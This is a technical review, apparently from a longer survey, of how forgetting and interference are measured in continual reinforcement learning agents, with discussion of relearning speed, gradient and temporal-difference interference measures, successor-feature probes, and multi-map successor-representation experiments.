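Psychologists have used both kinds of measure. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory by relearning in the nineteenth century, and in 1989 Hetherington and Seidenberg showed that forgetting in McCloskey and Cohen's addition networks looked less severe by that measure. Ashley and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure affects how methods rank. They trained small networks on two handwritten digits from a standard dataset, then on two others, and repeated both phases. The networks differed only in the optimiser, the rule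 that turns errors into weight changes. RMSProp was far ahead of the other three optimisers in accuracy on the first pair of digits after the second phase, but plain gradient descent was the clear leader in speed of relearning.

When Ashley and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of clothing, accuracy on the old classes fell below 0.1% with all four optimisers, so the retention score did not distinguish them. Relearning speed still differed, and plain gradient descent was again the fastest. They recommend reporting both scores. However, their phased experiments were in classification, and they say that measuring forgetting is an open problem when an agent also chooses its own actions.

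An agent can save steps when relearning A without remembering the old goal, because what it learns about the walls during stage 2 would help it at A even if it had never been there. A control agent that skips stage 1 can separate the two effects. If the control learns B first and then needs 12,000 steps for A, only 2,000 of the 40,000 steps saved in the example come from earlier experience of A. The other 38,000 come from general knowledge of the maze. That knowledge is useful, and successor features should supply it, but it doesn't show that the agent remembered A.

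Relearning scores are rare. Five of the seven benchmarks compared in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* report forgetting, but none reports how much faster an agent relearns a task than it first learned it.

### Agents with little to forget

A low forgetting score can mean that the agent never learned much. *Continual World* contains several examples. In its main sequence, an agent trains on ten robot-arm tasks for a million steps each, then on the same ten again. Wołczyk and colleagues average forgetting and final performance over the same tasks, so the sum of the two is the average success rate immediately after training on each task.

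| Method | Final average | Forgetting | Straight after training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |

Fine-tuning simply continues training the same network. L2 penalises any change to the weights, PackNet reserves and freezes part of the network for each task, and Perfect Memory keeps every past transition for replay. L2, PackNet and Perfect Memory show similar amounts of forgetting, but Perfect Memory had reached only 19% success to begin with, and L2 mostly protected old tasks by preventing the network from learning new ones.

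Some methods have a forgetting score of zero by construction because they store separate parameters for every task and are given the task's identity. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves most of its methods out of the table of forgetting scores for this reason. An agent that keeps a separate table of successor features for each goal and receives the goal's label also scores zero. The useful measurements for such agents are how much memory they need and whether they can pick the right table without the label.

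An average can also hide a loss on a single task. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) trained a robot controller on eight tasks in sequence and raised its average success over them from 63.7% to 74.8%, while LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, lowered it to 11.7%. The gap leaves little doubt about which method retained more. But the average could have risen by the same 11.1 points if seven tasks had improved and one had got worse. Only the full table, with one column per task, can rule that out.

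### What else moves the scores

In many maze experiments, researchers record the reward the agent collects during training instead of pausing for tests. Chua and colleagues use cumulative return, and Côté-Gauthier and colleagues use return over time. This requires no extra testing, but the measure combines the effects of learning and retention.

Two agents can earn the same cumulative return even if one forgets every earlier goal and the other does not. In an invented example, each agent goes through four stages of 100,000 steps, two with new goals and two in which those goals return. An agent earns nothing until it has learned the current goal and full reward from then on. The first agent takes 20,000 steps to learn in every stage, so it retains nothing. The second takes 35,000 steps to learn each new goal but only 5,000 when a goal returns, which is 86% fewer. Both lose 80,000 steps' worth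 of reward in total, so their cumulative returns are equal. Totalling the return separately for each stage would reveal the difference.

The drop at the switch is the return just before a change of goal minus the return just after it. It is the most visible feature of these curves and the easiest to misread, and it is less informative than how quickly the curve recovers. If the agent gets no signal that the goal has moved, it goes to the old one, so the return drops just as far for an agent that remembers both goals perfectly as for one that has forgotten everything about the goal that has come back. If an agent never learned B, its return hardly drops at all when A comes back, because it was already low.

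Even the recovery depends on exploration. In the experiment of Côté-Gauthier and colleagues, the agents acted entirely at random for the first 5,000 steps. The share of random actions then fell to 10% by step 25,000 and stayed there. The first exposure to A therefore includes a long random stretch that the second doesn't, and an agent could appear to relearn A thousands of steps faster for that reason alone. Both exposures to B took place with 10% random actions, so they make a cleaner comparison.

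A low exploration rate can also slow recovery, because an agent that keeps heading to the old goal takes longer to find the new one by chance. Lehnert and colleagues avoided this in some experiments by making their agents act almost entirely at random after each move of the goal. Both approaches are reasonable, but they can produce very different relearning times for the same learner.

Keeping or emptying the replay buffer can raise or lower the scores. If the buffer survives the switch, the network keeps training on records of A during stage 2, so good retention may be due to the buffer rather than the network. If the experimenter empties the buffer, the network has little to train on when A returns. The DQN of Côté-Gauthier and colleagues made no updates for the first 5,000 steps after each switch, so it could only act on its old values during that time. Chua and colleagues ran their agents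 both with and without emptying the buffer.

In *Continual World*, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on a sequence of ten tasks and then repeated the sequence. Although the agents had already learned every task, forward transfer fell from 0.32 in the first pass to 0.08 in the second with fine-tuning, and from 0.21 to 0.17 with PackNet. This drop is weak evidence that the networks had lost the earlier tasks, because the training setup could also have slowed relearning. When the researchers trained networks on one task twice in a row, they sometimes found little benefit, which they traced to emptying the replay buffer and taking 10,000 random steps at the start of each task. Transfer improved when they kept the buffer or let the current policy explore. In the long sequence, each repeated task also got a new output layer, so the agent couldn't use part of what it had learned.

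Success rate also hides differences between agents near its ceiling and floor. Two agents can both score 100% when A returns, even if one takes the shortest path and the other wanders until just before the time limit. In a small maze with a generous time limit, a random walk often reaches the goal, so an agent that has forgotten everything may still score well above zero. Path length is a more sensitive measure than success rate in both cases.

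The interval between tests also affects the measured saving. Wołczyk and colleagues tested their agents every 20,000 steps. On that schedule, the invented agent's 50,000 and 10,000 steps would be recorded as 60,000 and 20,000, and its measured saving would fall from 80% to 67%.

### Graham's graph experiment

In a master's thesis written in 2023 and posted online in August 2026, Graham used path length to measure whether an agent forgets more when the second task is similar to the first or when it is different. This is easier to study in agents that store action values in a table, because they have no shared network weights that could complicate the answer.

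The agents walked along the edges of a Voronoi diagram, a division of the plane into cells around a set of points. Moving some of the points changed which junctions were connected, and larger movements tended to produce less similar graphs. Each agent trained for 2,500 episodes on the original graph and for another 2,500 on one of ten altered versions. The goal was always the easternmost junction, so the dynamics changed and the reward didn't, the reverse of the A, B, A, B design. Graham then returned the agent to the westernmost junction of the original graph and counted its steps to the goal:

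Forgetting = | steps after the second task − steps after the first task |

Graham ran a hundred trials at each of three graph sizes. Most scores were low, but some reached about 7,000 steps, and the smallest graphs gave the most variable results. On the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar pairs of graphs, about half as high for less similar pairs, and higher again for the most different. The largest size showed no visible trend. Few pairs were at either extreme of the similarity scale, and Graham found no statistically significant independent effect of similarity.

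The scoring could have hidden a real effect, because it uses an absolute value and so counts an agent that finds a shorter route after the second task as having forgotten. The test also involved a lot of chance, because the agent chose its actions at random, with a preference for higher values that weakens as the values get closer together. With the thesis's settings (γ of 0.9 and a softmax temperature of 0.1), an agent with perfect action values that is 20 steps from the goal picks the right move only 39% of the time when one of its three available moves leads towards the goal and the other two lead away. A random walk would pick it 33% of the time.

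An agent whose table hadn't changed could take very different numbers of steps on two tests, and the score would count the difference as forgetting. The null result is therefore weak evidence that similarity doesn't matter. Graham left retraining on the first graph to future work, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the agents would have recovered.

### Freezing the agent

Agents that store reward weights separately allow a better test. The experimenter saves a copy of the weights for A at the end of stage 1. At the end of stage 2, they stop all learning, set exploration to the same low level for every agent, and test the agent on goal A from every cell in the maze. With its current weights, the agent will usually walk to B, which reveals little about its memory. Two further tests are more useful.

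In one condition, the experimenter restores the saved weights for A and changes nothing else. In the other, the experimenter discards them and estimates new weights by regression from a small sample of transitions. This sample should come from a random walk and be the same for every agent, so that differences in exploration don't affect the results. It must include some arrivals at A, because without any reward the regression would set all the weights to zero.

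| Old weights restored | Weights re-estimated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches A | Agent reaches A | The agent lost only its reward weights |
| Agent fails | Agent reaches A | The base features changed their meaning but still hold the needed information |
| Agent reaches A | Agent fails | The features survived, but the sample was too small or too noisy |
| Agent fails | Agent fails | The damage is in the successor features or the base features |

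The second row shows the corridor in which two features switched places. After the switch, the old weights assign the reward to the wrong cell, but a few new observations correct this. Restoring the old weights without those observations would greatly overstate the loss.

When both tests fail, the experimenter can check how well the re-estimated weights predict reward on transitions outside the sample. If the predictions are good, the base features still distinguish A from other cells, so the successor features are at fault. They may describe the policy for B, as in the five-cell maze, where an agent with perfect reward weights was stuck at the junction. If the predictions are poor even with a larger sample, the base features no longer distinguish A from other cells.

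Both tests need a baseline from the end of stage 1, since re-estimated weights may work less well than the originals even before the agent has seen B. A third goal, C, where the agent has never received a reward, is a good control. If the agent does as well at C as at A after re-estimating its weights, it has a good general map of the maze but no particular memory of A. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) similarly tests robot models on tasks held out from training.

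Simple SF's network takes the reward weights as an input when it computes the successor features, so this test needs an extra step. Restoring the old weights also determines which policy the network evaluates, while re-estimated weights may be unlike any it was trained on. The experimenter can separate the weights' two roles by giving the network the old weights as input and multiplying its output by the new ones.

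A DQN has no reward weights to restore. If its input doesn't indicate where the goal is, it has only one set of action values for each cell, and these can't be right for both A and B. Once it has learned B, it will inevitably fail at A, so comparing it with an agent that has just received the old weights would be unfair. It would be fairer to retrain only the DQN's last layer, on the same small sample that the other agent uses to re-estimate its weights.

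## Measuring interference inside the learner

An agent's return can stay the same while its stored values get worse. In the five-cell maze, an agent that has learned to reach R2 has values of 0.9 for going right from the junction and 0.729 for going left. Suppose four updates at other cells each lower the value for going right by 0.05. After three updates it is 0.75, so the agent still turns right and earns the full reward. The fourth lowers it to 0.7, and the agent now keeps turning left whenever it comes back to the junction. Its return collapses completely after this update, although the earlier three each did the same amount of damage.

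Return can also fall without the value estimates getting worse, for instance when the agent gives up some reward to explore. Liu and colleagues cite both problems as reasons to measure interference in an agent's value estimates instead of its behaviour. The basic method is to let the agent make one update and check whether the error at another state went up or down.

### What one update does to another state

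Write θ for all the weights of a network, and L(θ; s, a) for half the squared difference between the true value of a state-action pair and the network's estimate. If an update at one pair changes the weights from θ to θ′, its effect on another pair (s, a) is

L(θ′; s, a) − L(θ; s, a)

A positive number means that the error grew, which is interference. A negative number means that the update helped.

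The gradient ∇L lists how quickly the error rises as each weight increases. An update at (s₀, a₀) moves the weights a small distance the other way, so θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; s₀, a₀). For a small learning rate α, the effect on (s, a) is then roughly

−α ∇L(θ; s₀, a₀) · ∇L(θ; s, a)

Gradient alignment is the dot product of the gradients of the two errors. A gradient step that reduces one error also reduces the other if the alignment is positive, and increases it if the alignment is negative.

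In a simple example, a learner has two weights and estimates the value of a cell as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the cell's features. The weights start at (0, 0.5), α is 0.2, and the learner makes one update, at cell A.

| Cell | Features | True value | Estimate before | Estimate after | Alignment with A | Predicted change in error | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.08 |
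| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.095 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.25 | +0.05 | +0.055 |

The estimate at A was 0.5 too low, so the update added 0.1 to both weights. This also improved the estimate at B, which was too low, but worsened the one at C, which was already too high. Weights of (1, 0) would give the right value in all three cells, so the damage at C doesn't come from a lack of capacity. A few updates at C would repair it, but an agent whose goal has moved may not visit C again for a long time.

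Some researchers compare only the gradients of the value estimates, leaving out the errors. Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues (2020) do this in *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks*, and divide by the lengths of the gradients to give a score between −1 and 1. In the example, the score with A is 0.71 for both B and C, because each shares one feature with A. The score therefore shows how far an update spreads but not whether it does harm. A score of zero is easier to interpret. B and C share no features, so their score is zero and an update at one can't change the estimate at the other. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) shows that this holds for any linear learner.

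Ghiassian and colleagues measured this overlap between all pairs of 500 states in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The policy was fixed, and the networks only had to predict its values. Encoding the networks' inputs, the car's position and speed, as a long list of zeros and ones reduced the overlap in almost all cases, and the networks usually learned faster.

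The effects of single updates also add up to forgetting. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one left, so the changes in a cell's error during stage 2 sum exactly to its error at the end of the stage minus its error at the start. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) uses the gradient version of this sum for image classification. It multiplies each alignment by the learning rate, adds the results over all later training, and shows that a positive total lowers an upper bound on forgetting.

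### Interference as a loss of value

In the example the true values were fixed. In a maze they depend on the agent's policy, which changes as the agent learns, so the error at a cell can grow just because the policy has improved and the estimate hasn't caught up. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* therefore compares every policy with the same standard, the optimal action values Q\*. The distance from the optimum is the average of Q\*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) over a sample of state-action pairs, where π is the agent's current greedy policy. Interference is the increase in this distance after an update. Since Q\* is the same before and after, it cancels:

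interference = average of [Q^(π before)(s, a) − Q^(π after)(s, a)]

If an update lowers the agent's discounted reward by 0.05 on average, the update's interference is 0.05. A researcher with a simulator can estimate this by running the old and new policies many times from each sampled pair, but doing so for every update takes a lot of computation.

The definition solves the moving-target problem, but it can't detect damage that leaves the agent's actions unchanged. The first three updates at the junction would all score zero. In effect, the definition measures return after each update and from many starting points.

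A simple average over a whole run would hide the worst updates. If 900 updates each improve the policy by 0.01 and 100 each make it worse by 0.09, the average change is zero, although a tenth of the updates did considerable damage. The researchers instead average only the worst 10% of updates, which here gives a decline of 0.09. They took this measure from finance, where analysts use it to describe the risk of rare large losses.

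### Two rooms with opposite routes

The same researchers built Two-Rooms to provoke interference. It is an earlier version of the two-room maze that Liu and colleagues used. The agent has to go up and to the right in room one, and down and to the left in room two. As in the later version, the agent's input includes a label for the room. The agent spends 10,000 steps in room one, which is enough to learn a nearly optimal policy, and then 70,000 steps in room two, far more than it needs. It returns to room one for the last 10,000 steps.

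The label makes the return to room one easier to interpret than the return of an old goal in an unlabelled maze. An agent with perfect memory would have no reason to try the other room's route first, so its performance shouldn't drop.

The researchers compared three agents over 10 runs each. One was a Q-learner with tile coding, which lays several overlapping grids over a room and describes a position by the tile it falls in on each grid. The two rooms had separate tiles. The other two agents were DQNs, one trained with the Adam optimiser and the other with RMSProp.

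For the tile-coding agent, training in one room didn't interfere with learning in the other. Both DQNs performed worse when they returned to room one. The DQN with RMSProp didn't recover the optimal policy, and the DQN with Adam learned more slowly than it would have from scratch. Forgetting alone can't explain the slow relearning, because an agent that had only forgotten room one would learn it at least as fast as a new agent. The long training in room two must also have caused negative transfer or a loss of plasticity, but the experiment doesn't show which.

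The tile-coding agent benefited from its designers separating the two rooms by hand, but this also prevented it from using what it learned in one room to help in the other. An agent in a maze with moving goals can't fully copy this approach. Successor features are useful because an agent can share them between goals, and separating everything by goal would remove that benefit.

### A cheaper measure from temporal-difference errors

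Liu and colleagues base their 2023 definition of interference on the temporal-difference error, which can be computed without a simulator. Training is supposed to reduce this error, so an update that increases it has made the learner worse by that measure. The definition has four levels and uses "iteration" to mean a stretch of training in which the policy stays fixed and only the value estimates change.

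| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy change | Squared expected temporal-difference error at one state-action pair after an update, minus the same quantity before it |
| Update interference | Average accuracy change over a sample of pairs, or zero if the average is negative |
| Iteration interference | Average update interference within one iteration |
| Interference across iterations | Average of the worst 10% of iterations in a run |

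In practice, the experimenter keeps a sample of about 1,000 past transitions and computes the squared error on them before and after an update. Each squared error is based on a single recorded outcome, so it includes some chance variation that the expected error doesn't. This variation is nearly the same before and after the update, so most of it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. It cancels completely if the environment is deterministic or if the agent uses a target network.

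This also takes less computation than gradient alignment because it needs only one forward pass through the network for each transition. Alignment also needs a backward pass and gives only an approximation.

The evidence that the easily computed measure, the change in squared temporal-difference error, tracks the exact one is mostly empirical. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* proves that the distance from the optimal values is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the average expected error, multiplied by a further factor for any mismatch between the sampled states and the ones that matter. With γ at 0.99, the first factor alone is 200, so the bound is very loose. But the two measures correlated significantly in both Two-Rooms and a pole-balancing task. Estimating each policy's values from stored data worked worse, although it seems more direct.

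One weakness of this definition for studying forgetting is that averaging over states can hide damage to a few of them. In the earlier example, the average change over cells A, B and C was −0.04, so the update interference would be zero even though C got worse. An experimenter measuring forgetting of an old task should therefore sample transitions only from that task.

Second, the measure can count correct learning as damage. An agent that learns that a goal has moved will have larger errors on its old records, which still show the reward in the old place. This isn't a problem in Two-Rooms, because the room label keeps the old records true.

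### What goes along with high interference

The 2020 experiments varied the sizes of the replay buffer, training batch and network, and how often the target network was refreshed. In both Two-Rooms and pole-balancing, agents with more interference tended to receive less reward, learn more slowly and sustain good performance for shorter periods. Some of this correlation follows from the definition, which counts a loss of expected reward as interference.

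In Two-Rooms, agents without target networks were an exception because they had both high interference and high average returns. They oscillated but reached higher returns than agents with target networks, which were still improving when the measurements began.

Liu and colleagues later compared interference in the value estimates with degradation in performance, which they defined as the best performance so far minus the performance after the current iteration. They again averaged the worst 10%. They ran 360 agents with target networks and 360 without, in pole-balancing and in Acrobot, where an agent has to swing up a two-link arm. With target networks, interference and degradation were strongly correlated. Without them, the comparison was not very informative because many agents were so unstable that they learned almost nothing and had little performance to lose.

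They found a similar correlation, with several outliers, in agents that first learned from recorded data and then continued to learn by acting. However, they did not carefully control exploration or the contents of the replay buffer, and they note that other factors also affect degradation.

The two papers report different effects of target networks on interference. In the 2020 experiments, target networks reduced interference in Two-Rooms but increased it in pole-balancing. In the 2023 experiments, they reduced it in both tasks. The 2023 agents held their policy fixed for 100 to 400 steps at a time, and the 2023 paper defined interference differently. Either change could explain the reversal in pole-balancing. It would be unsafe to assume that a target network reduces interference in a maze agent.

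The effect of network size is also unclear. Liu and colleagues found more interference in networks with larger hidden layers, while Ghiassian and colleagues generally found less. But Liu and colleagues compared layers of 64 to 512 units in agents that chose their own actions, while Ghiassian and colleagues compared layers of 5 to 75 units in networks that predicted the values of a fixed policy. The two studies also used different measures of interference, which can give different results because gradients can overlap heavily when little damage occurs.

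The 2020 researchers updated the last layer and the internal layers of a pole-balancing agent separately and measured the interference from each. Of their findings, this comparison is the most relevant to successor features. The interference figures are averages of the worst 10% of updates over 10 runs. For scale, the agents' performance was between 84 and 90.

| Training method | Internal layers | Last layer |
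|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.05 | 18.23 |
| Lower learning rate in the last layer | 3.83 | 14.05 |
| Sparse features | 3.48 | 5.09 |

The last layer multiplies the network's features by a set of weights, much as a successor-feature agent multiplies ψ by w. Every state uses the same weights, so changing them affects values everywhere. A successor-feature agent needs this broad effect to adapt when the reward changes, but a bad estimate of w also distorts values everywhere. In the pole-balancing agent, sparse features, most of which are zero in any given state, limited how many states each weight change affected.

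### Training a network to resist interference

Liu and colleagues also used their measure to design a training objective. Their methods, which they call online-aware, optimize the weights so that the error over the whole replay buffer will still be low after several more updates, whereas ordinary training minimizes only the current error.

The version that worked best uses Reptile, a simple form of meta-learning (training a network so that it will learn well later). From its current weights θ, the agent makes several trial updates on random batches from the buffer and arrives at new weights θₙ. It then moves only part of the way towards them:

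θ ← θ + α(θₙ − θ)

The agent repeats this after every step in the environment. Reptile is known to increase gradient alignment indirectly, by favouring weights for which the gradients of different batches point in similar directions.

Without target networks, online-aware training reduced interference and degradation and raised returns in both pole-balancing and Acrobot, averaged over 30 runs. Two simpler remedies, using larger batches and adding gradient alignment directly to the training objective, were less effective. Batches 10 to 40 times larger generally gave poor results and in two cases increased interference. With target networks, online-aware training helped noticeably in pole-balancing but only slightly in Acrobot, where the agents were already learning reasonably well.

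This is better evidence that interference causes instability than the correlations are, because the researchers intervened on interference. However, each agent had only one task, whose reward never changed, so the results show that the method stabilises learning within a task, but not whether it would help an agent remember an old goal.

### Probes for successor features

All these measures use action values. Chua and colleagues instead examined successor features directly, by comparing the features of different states with each other or with a known correct answer.

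The simplest measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the three-cell corridor, the successor features of A are (1, 0.9) and those of B are (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.67. Some similarity is normal, because neighbouring cells lead to many of the same places. But Chua and colleagues trained features in a two-room gridworld with only the standard temporal-difference rule, which a constant output can satisfy perfectly. The average similarity rose towards 1, which means the network had almost stopped distinguishing between states.

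They confirmed this with two cluster scores, and the collapsed features did badly on both. The silhouette score is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The Davies–Bouldin score compares the spread within clusters to the distance between them, so a lower score is better.

A third probe tests whether the features are accurate. In a small gridworld, an experimenter can calculate the successor representation exactly from a policy's transition probabilities. Chua and colleagues trained a small non-linear decoder network to predict this representation from an agent's successor features, and measured its mean squared error. In a 10 × 10 maze with a central wall, Simple SF had low error whether the agent saw the whole maze or only its surroundings. Features trained to reconstruct the next image and features built on a fixed random network had low error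 with the partial view but high error with the full one.

They also compared the features with the true table using rank correlation, which needs no decoder. The table below gives the results after training in the same maze. With the full view, the listed agents' correlations started at about 0.11.

| Agent | Full view | Partial view |
|---|---|---|
| Simple SF | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Base features pushed to differ between states | 0.34 | 0.29 |
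| Base features trained to reconstruct images | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Fixed random base features | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Good scores on these probes don't guarantee good behaviour. With the full view, the agent whose base features were pushed apart had about the same correlation as Simple SF, but it had more trouble learning an effective policy. An agent that combined three losses reached a correlation of 0.34 with the partial view, but its learning was unstable. Chua and colleagues warn that neatly clustered features may not lead to an effective policy.

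The probes also don't measure forgetting. If the two features in the corridor switch places, A's features become (0.9, 1) and B's become (1, 0). The agent's old reward weights no longer fit, but the cosine similarity between A and B is still 0.67, the cluster scores don't change, and a newly trained decoder can undo the switch.

Accuracy can be misleading in a different way. When the goal in the five-cell maze moves from L2 to R2, an agent that relearns its successor features may end up matching the true table for the new policy exactly. It would pass an accuracy test even if it had lost everything it knew about the old policy. Conversely, features that are inaccurate at the end of stage 2 may have been just as inaccurate at the end of stage 1.

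To measure forgetting, an experimenter would have to probe the agent after each stage against the true table for the policy that leads to goal A. Comparing the decoder from stage 1 with a newly trained one would then distinguish a change in the features' meaning from a loss of information, much as restoring and re-estimating the reward weights does. But a non-linear decoder might recover information that the agent can't use, since the agent only multiplies its features by w.

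### Update-level measures for successor features

No published study appears to have measured, update by update, how learning about one state damages the successor features of another. In the closest study, Wang and colleagues trained DQNs to reach a goal in a 15 × 15 maze using images as input. Most of the networks also had a second prediction task, which for some was to predict successor features. The researchers then froze the 150 resulting sets of features and tested how well new agents could use them to reach each of 173 goals.

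They did measure interference during the initial training, with a version of the temporal-difference measure, but they calculated it from errors in action values. Predicting successor features gave some of the best transfer in networks with sparse features and some of the worst in networks with ReLU, a standard type of unit. The researchers don't include low interference in their list of properties that the best features shared. Because they froze the features before testing new goals, the study also doesn't show how later learning would have changed them.

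Adapting the 2023 measure would be fairly simple. Successor features have their own temporal-difference error:

φ(s′) + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)

An experimenter could compute its squared length on stored transitions before and after each update. The formula contains no reward, so transitions stored before the goal moved would still be valid as long as the dynamics were the same. The measure would also avoid counting correct learning about a new reward as damage.

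The test would have to take the next action a′ from a saved copy of the old policy, because successor features for a new policy should differ from the old ones. It would also have to take the base features φ from a saved copy. Otherwise, a network whose features collapsed to a constant could reduce the error to zero, and the collapse would look like an improvement.

Some of the detected damage might not matter for a particular goal. If a feature has zero reward weight for goal A, errors in that feature don't affect the agent's values for A. Multiplying the change in ψ by the saved weights for A would separate this harmless damage from damage that could change the agent's route.

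## Experiments with a separate map or policy for each reward

The most direct way to protect old successor features is to keep a separate set for each reward, or for each group of similar rewards, and leave the old sets unchanged while the agent learns a new goal. This should prevent overwriting, but the sets take up memory, and the agent has to pick the right one when an old goal returns.

### 250 rewards in a four-room maze

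Barreto and colleagues tested their library of policies in a maze of four rooms containing 12 objects. The agent picked up an object by passing over it. Reaching the goal in the farthest room always gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The objects belonged to three classes. Every 20,000 steps, a new task began and each class got a new reward between −1 and 1, so objects that had been worth collecting might now be worth avoiding. Each run had 250 tasks, and the agents received a signal whenever the task changed.

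At every signal, the agent stored its current successor features and continued learning with a copy. It chose its actions by generalised policy improvement over all the stored sets and kept training whichever set had determined the action, so the old sets could still change.

Barreto and colleagues compared this agent with two that learn action values. The first was an ordinary Q-learner that reset its weights every time the reward changed. A version that kept its old weights did significantly worse, a clear case of negative transfer. The second agent used probabilistic policy reuse, storing one set of action values per task. At the start of each episode it picked a set, favouring those that had earned the most in the current task, and it followed the old policy from that set some of the time while learning a new one.

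Over 30 runs, policy reuse earned about twice as much per task as Q-learning, and the agent with successor features earned more than twice as much as policy reuse. This held whether the agent received features that predict the reward exactly or learned its features from the Q-learner's data on the first 20 tasks. The researchers also switched off generalised policy improvement, so that the agent used only its latest successor features. It still did better than policy reuse in the early tasks, but later the two performed equally well, so the full agent's lasting advantage came from its old policies.

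The rewards came from a continuous range, so no task repeated exactly, and the researchers didn't retest the agents on earlier tasks. The agents must have retained their old policies well enough for them to be useful in new tasks, but the experiment doesn't show how much of their original performance the agents would have kept on old tasks.

A second experiment, with a simulated two-joint robot arm, comes closer to a retention test. The agent trained on four target positions in turn, for 200,000 steps each, and the researchers tracked its performance on these and eight other targets throughout. Its return on each training target quickly became nearly optimal, and training on one target also improved performance on the others. But the agent had little opportunity to forget, because it had a separate network for each training target, every new transition trained all four networks, and it always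 received the correct reward weights.

### A belief over several successor maps

A library with one policy per task grows without limit, and in many settings nothing tells the agent that the reward has changed. Madarasz and Behrens designed the Bayesian successor representation to deal with both problems. It keeps a small number of successor maps, each of which serves a group of goals in similar places, called a context. For each context, the agent also records where rewards tend to occur. At every step, it does the following:

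1. It draws one map at random, with probabilities given by its current belief about which context it is in. It then takes the action with the highest value under that map and the current reward weights.
2. It corrects the reward weights using the reward it receives, and adds the transition to the replay buffer of the map it drew.
3. It updates the successor maps, each in proportion to its belief in that map. In larger problems, where this would take too much computation, it updates only the most likely map or the one it drew.
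4. It calculates a smoothed reward for the cell it visited three steps ago, which is a weighted average of the rewards from three steps before that visit to three steps after it.
5. It compares the smoothed reward with each context's record and shifts its belief towards the contexts that predicted it well. It then corrects the record of the most likely context.

Smoothing lets neighbouring goals share a map, although their reward weights are no more similar than those of distant goals. With Madarasz and Behrens's settings, a goal worth 10 gives a smoothed reward of about 2.5 at the goal, 1.4 three steps before it, and 0 earlier on the path. The smoothed rewards therefore overlap for goals a couple of cells apart but not for goals on opposite sides of the maze.

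The agent tracks its belief with a particle filter, a set of 100 competing guesses about its most recent contexts. It keeps or drops each guess depending on how well the guess predicts the smoothed rewards. New guesses favour contexts the agent has been in lately but leave some probability for one it hasn't used yet.

Madarasz and Behrens first tested the method in an 8 × 8 maze with internal walls. The start and the goal both changed every 20 trials, and each trial ended when the agent reached the goal or after 75 steps. They gave the agents the new reward weights at each change, so the experiment tested only how well the agents reached a known goal. One agent had a single map, and the others could use four. The table shows the total steps Madarasz reports over 4,500 trials and the average per trial.

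| Agent | Total steps | Steps per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian successor representation | 34,100 | 7.6 |
| One map for each quarter of the maze, assigned in advance | 38,500 | 8.6 |
| Single map | 39,800 | 8.8 |
| Generalised policy improvement | 40,000 | 8.9 |

The Bayesian agent needed about 15% fewer steps than the agent with generalised policy improvement, which did no better than an agent with a single map. Once its four maps were in use, the agent with generalised policy improvement overwrote one at random whenever the goal changed. This design made it forget, but that can't be the main reason for its poor result, because it did worse with ten maps. Madarasz and Behrens conclude that it generalised badly from the maps it had, which fits their objection that the method can select a vague map over a precise map for a nearby goal.

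This experiment doesn't isolate retention either. The goal changed 225 times among only 64 cells, so some goals must have repeated, but the published results don't separate repeated goals from new ones. The Bayesian agent also used just four maps for all 225 goals, and it kept changing those maps.

The second maze added puddles, which filled the quarter opposite the goal and gave the agent a penalty of 1 each time it stepped into one. The reward changed every 30 trials, and only the agent with generalised policy improvement still received a signal when this happened. Penalties discourage agents from exploring, so the researchers also tried two bonuses that temporarily raise the reward an agent expects. The constant bonus applies everywhere, and the contextual bonus applies where rewards have usually occurred in the current context. The table gives total returns in thousands. The maximum is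 45, which an agent would get by reaching the goal in every trial without touching a puddle.

| Agent | No bonus | Constant bonus | Both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, four maps | 13.3 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| Bayesian, six maps | 13.1 | 23.8 | 28.3 |
| Four maps, drawn with equal probability | 11.9 | 20.2 | 21.6 |
| Single map | 12.0 | 20.1 | 17.9 |
| Generalised policy improvement, four maps | 20.1 | not tested | not tested |
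| Generalised policy improvement, six maps | 19.0 | not tested | not tested |

The Bayesian agent had the highest return overall, but only with the bonuses. Without them, generalised policy improvement had a return about 50% higher than the Bayesian agent's. Neither comparison is fair, because generalised policy improvement had a signal at each change and the Bayesian agent had bonuses. A more informative comparison is with an agent that used equal probabilities instead of its belief. With both bonuses, that agent's return was 21,600 and the Bayesian agent's was 27,100, so the benefit came partly from choosing the right map and not just from having several.

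In a continuous version of the first maze, the agents used neural networks instead of tables and were again not told when the rewards changed. After 250,000 steps, the Bayesian agent had collected 32,400 in reward, a single map with the constant bonus 31,000, and generalised policy improvement without a bonus 15,400. The difference between the Bayesian agent and the single map was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Better exploration accounted for much more of the improvement than separate maps did.

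Separate maps can also help when the layout changes. Madarasz and Behrens simulated a Y-shaped maze from rat experiments, in which two routes lead to the central goal and a barrier always blocks one of them. When the Bayesian agent couldn't reach the goal, the missing rewards along the blocked route shifted its belief towards a map that used the other route. Generalised policy improvement did poorly because it had to learn the detour explicitly.

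### Translating new features into old ones

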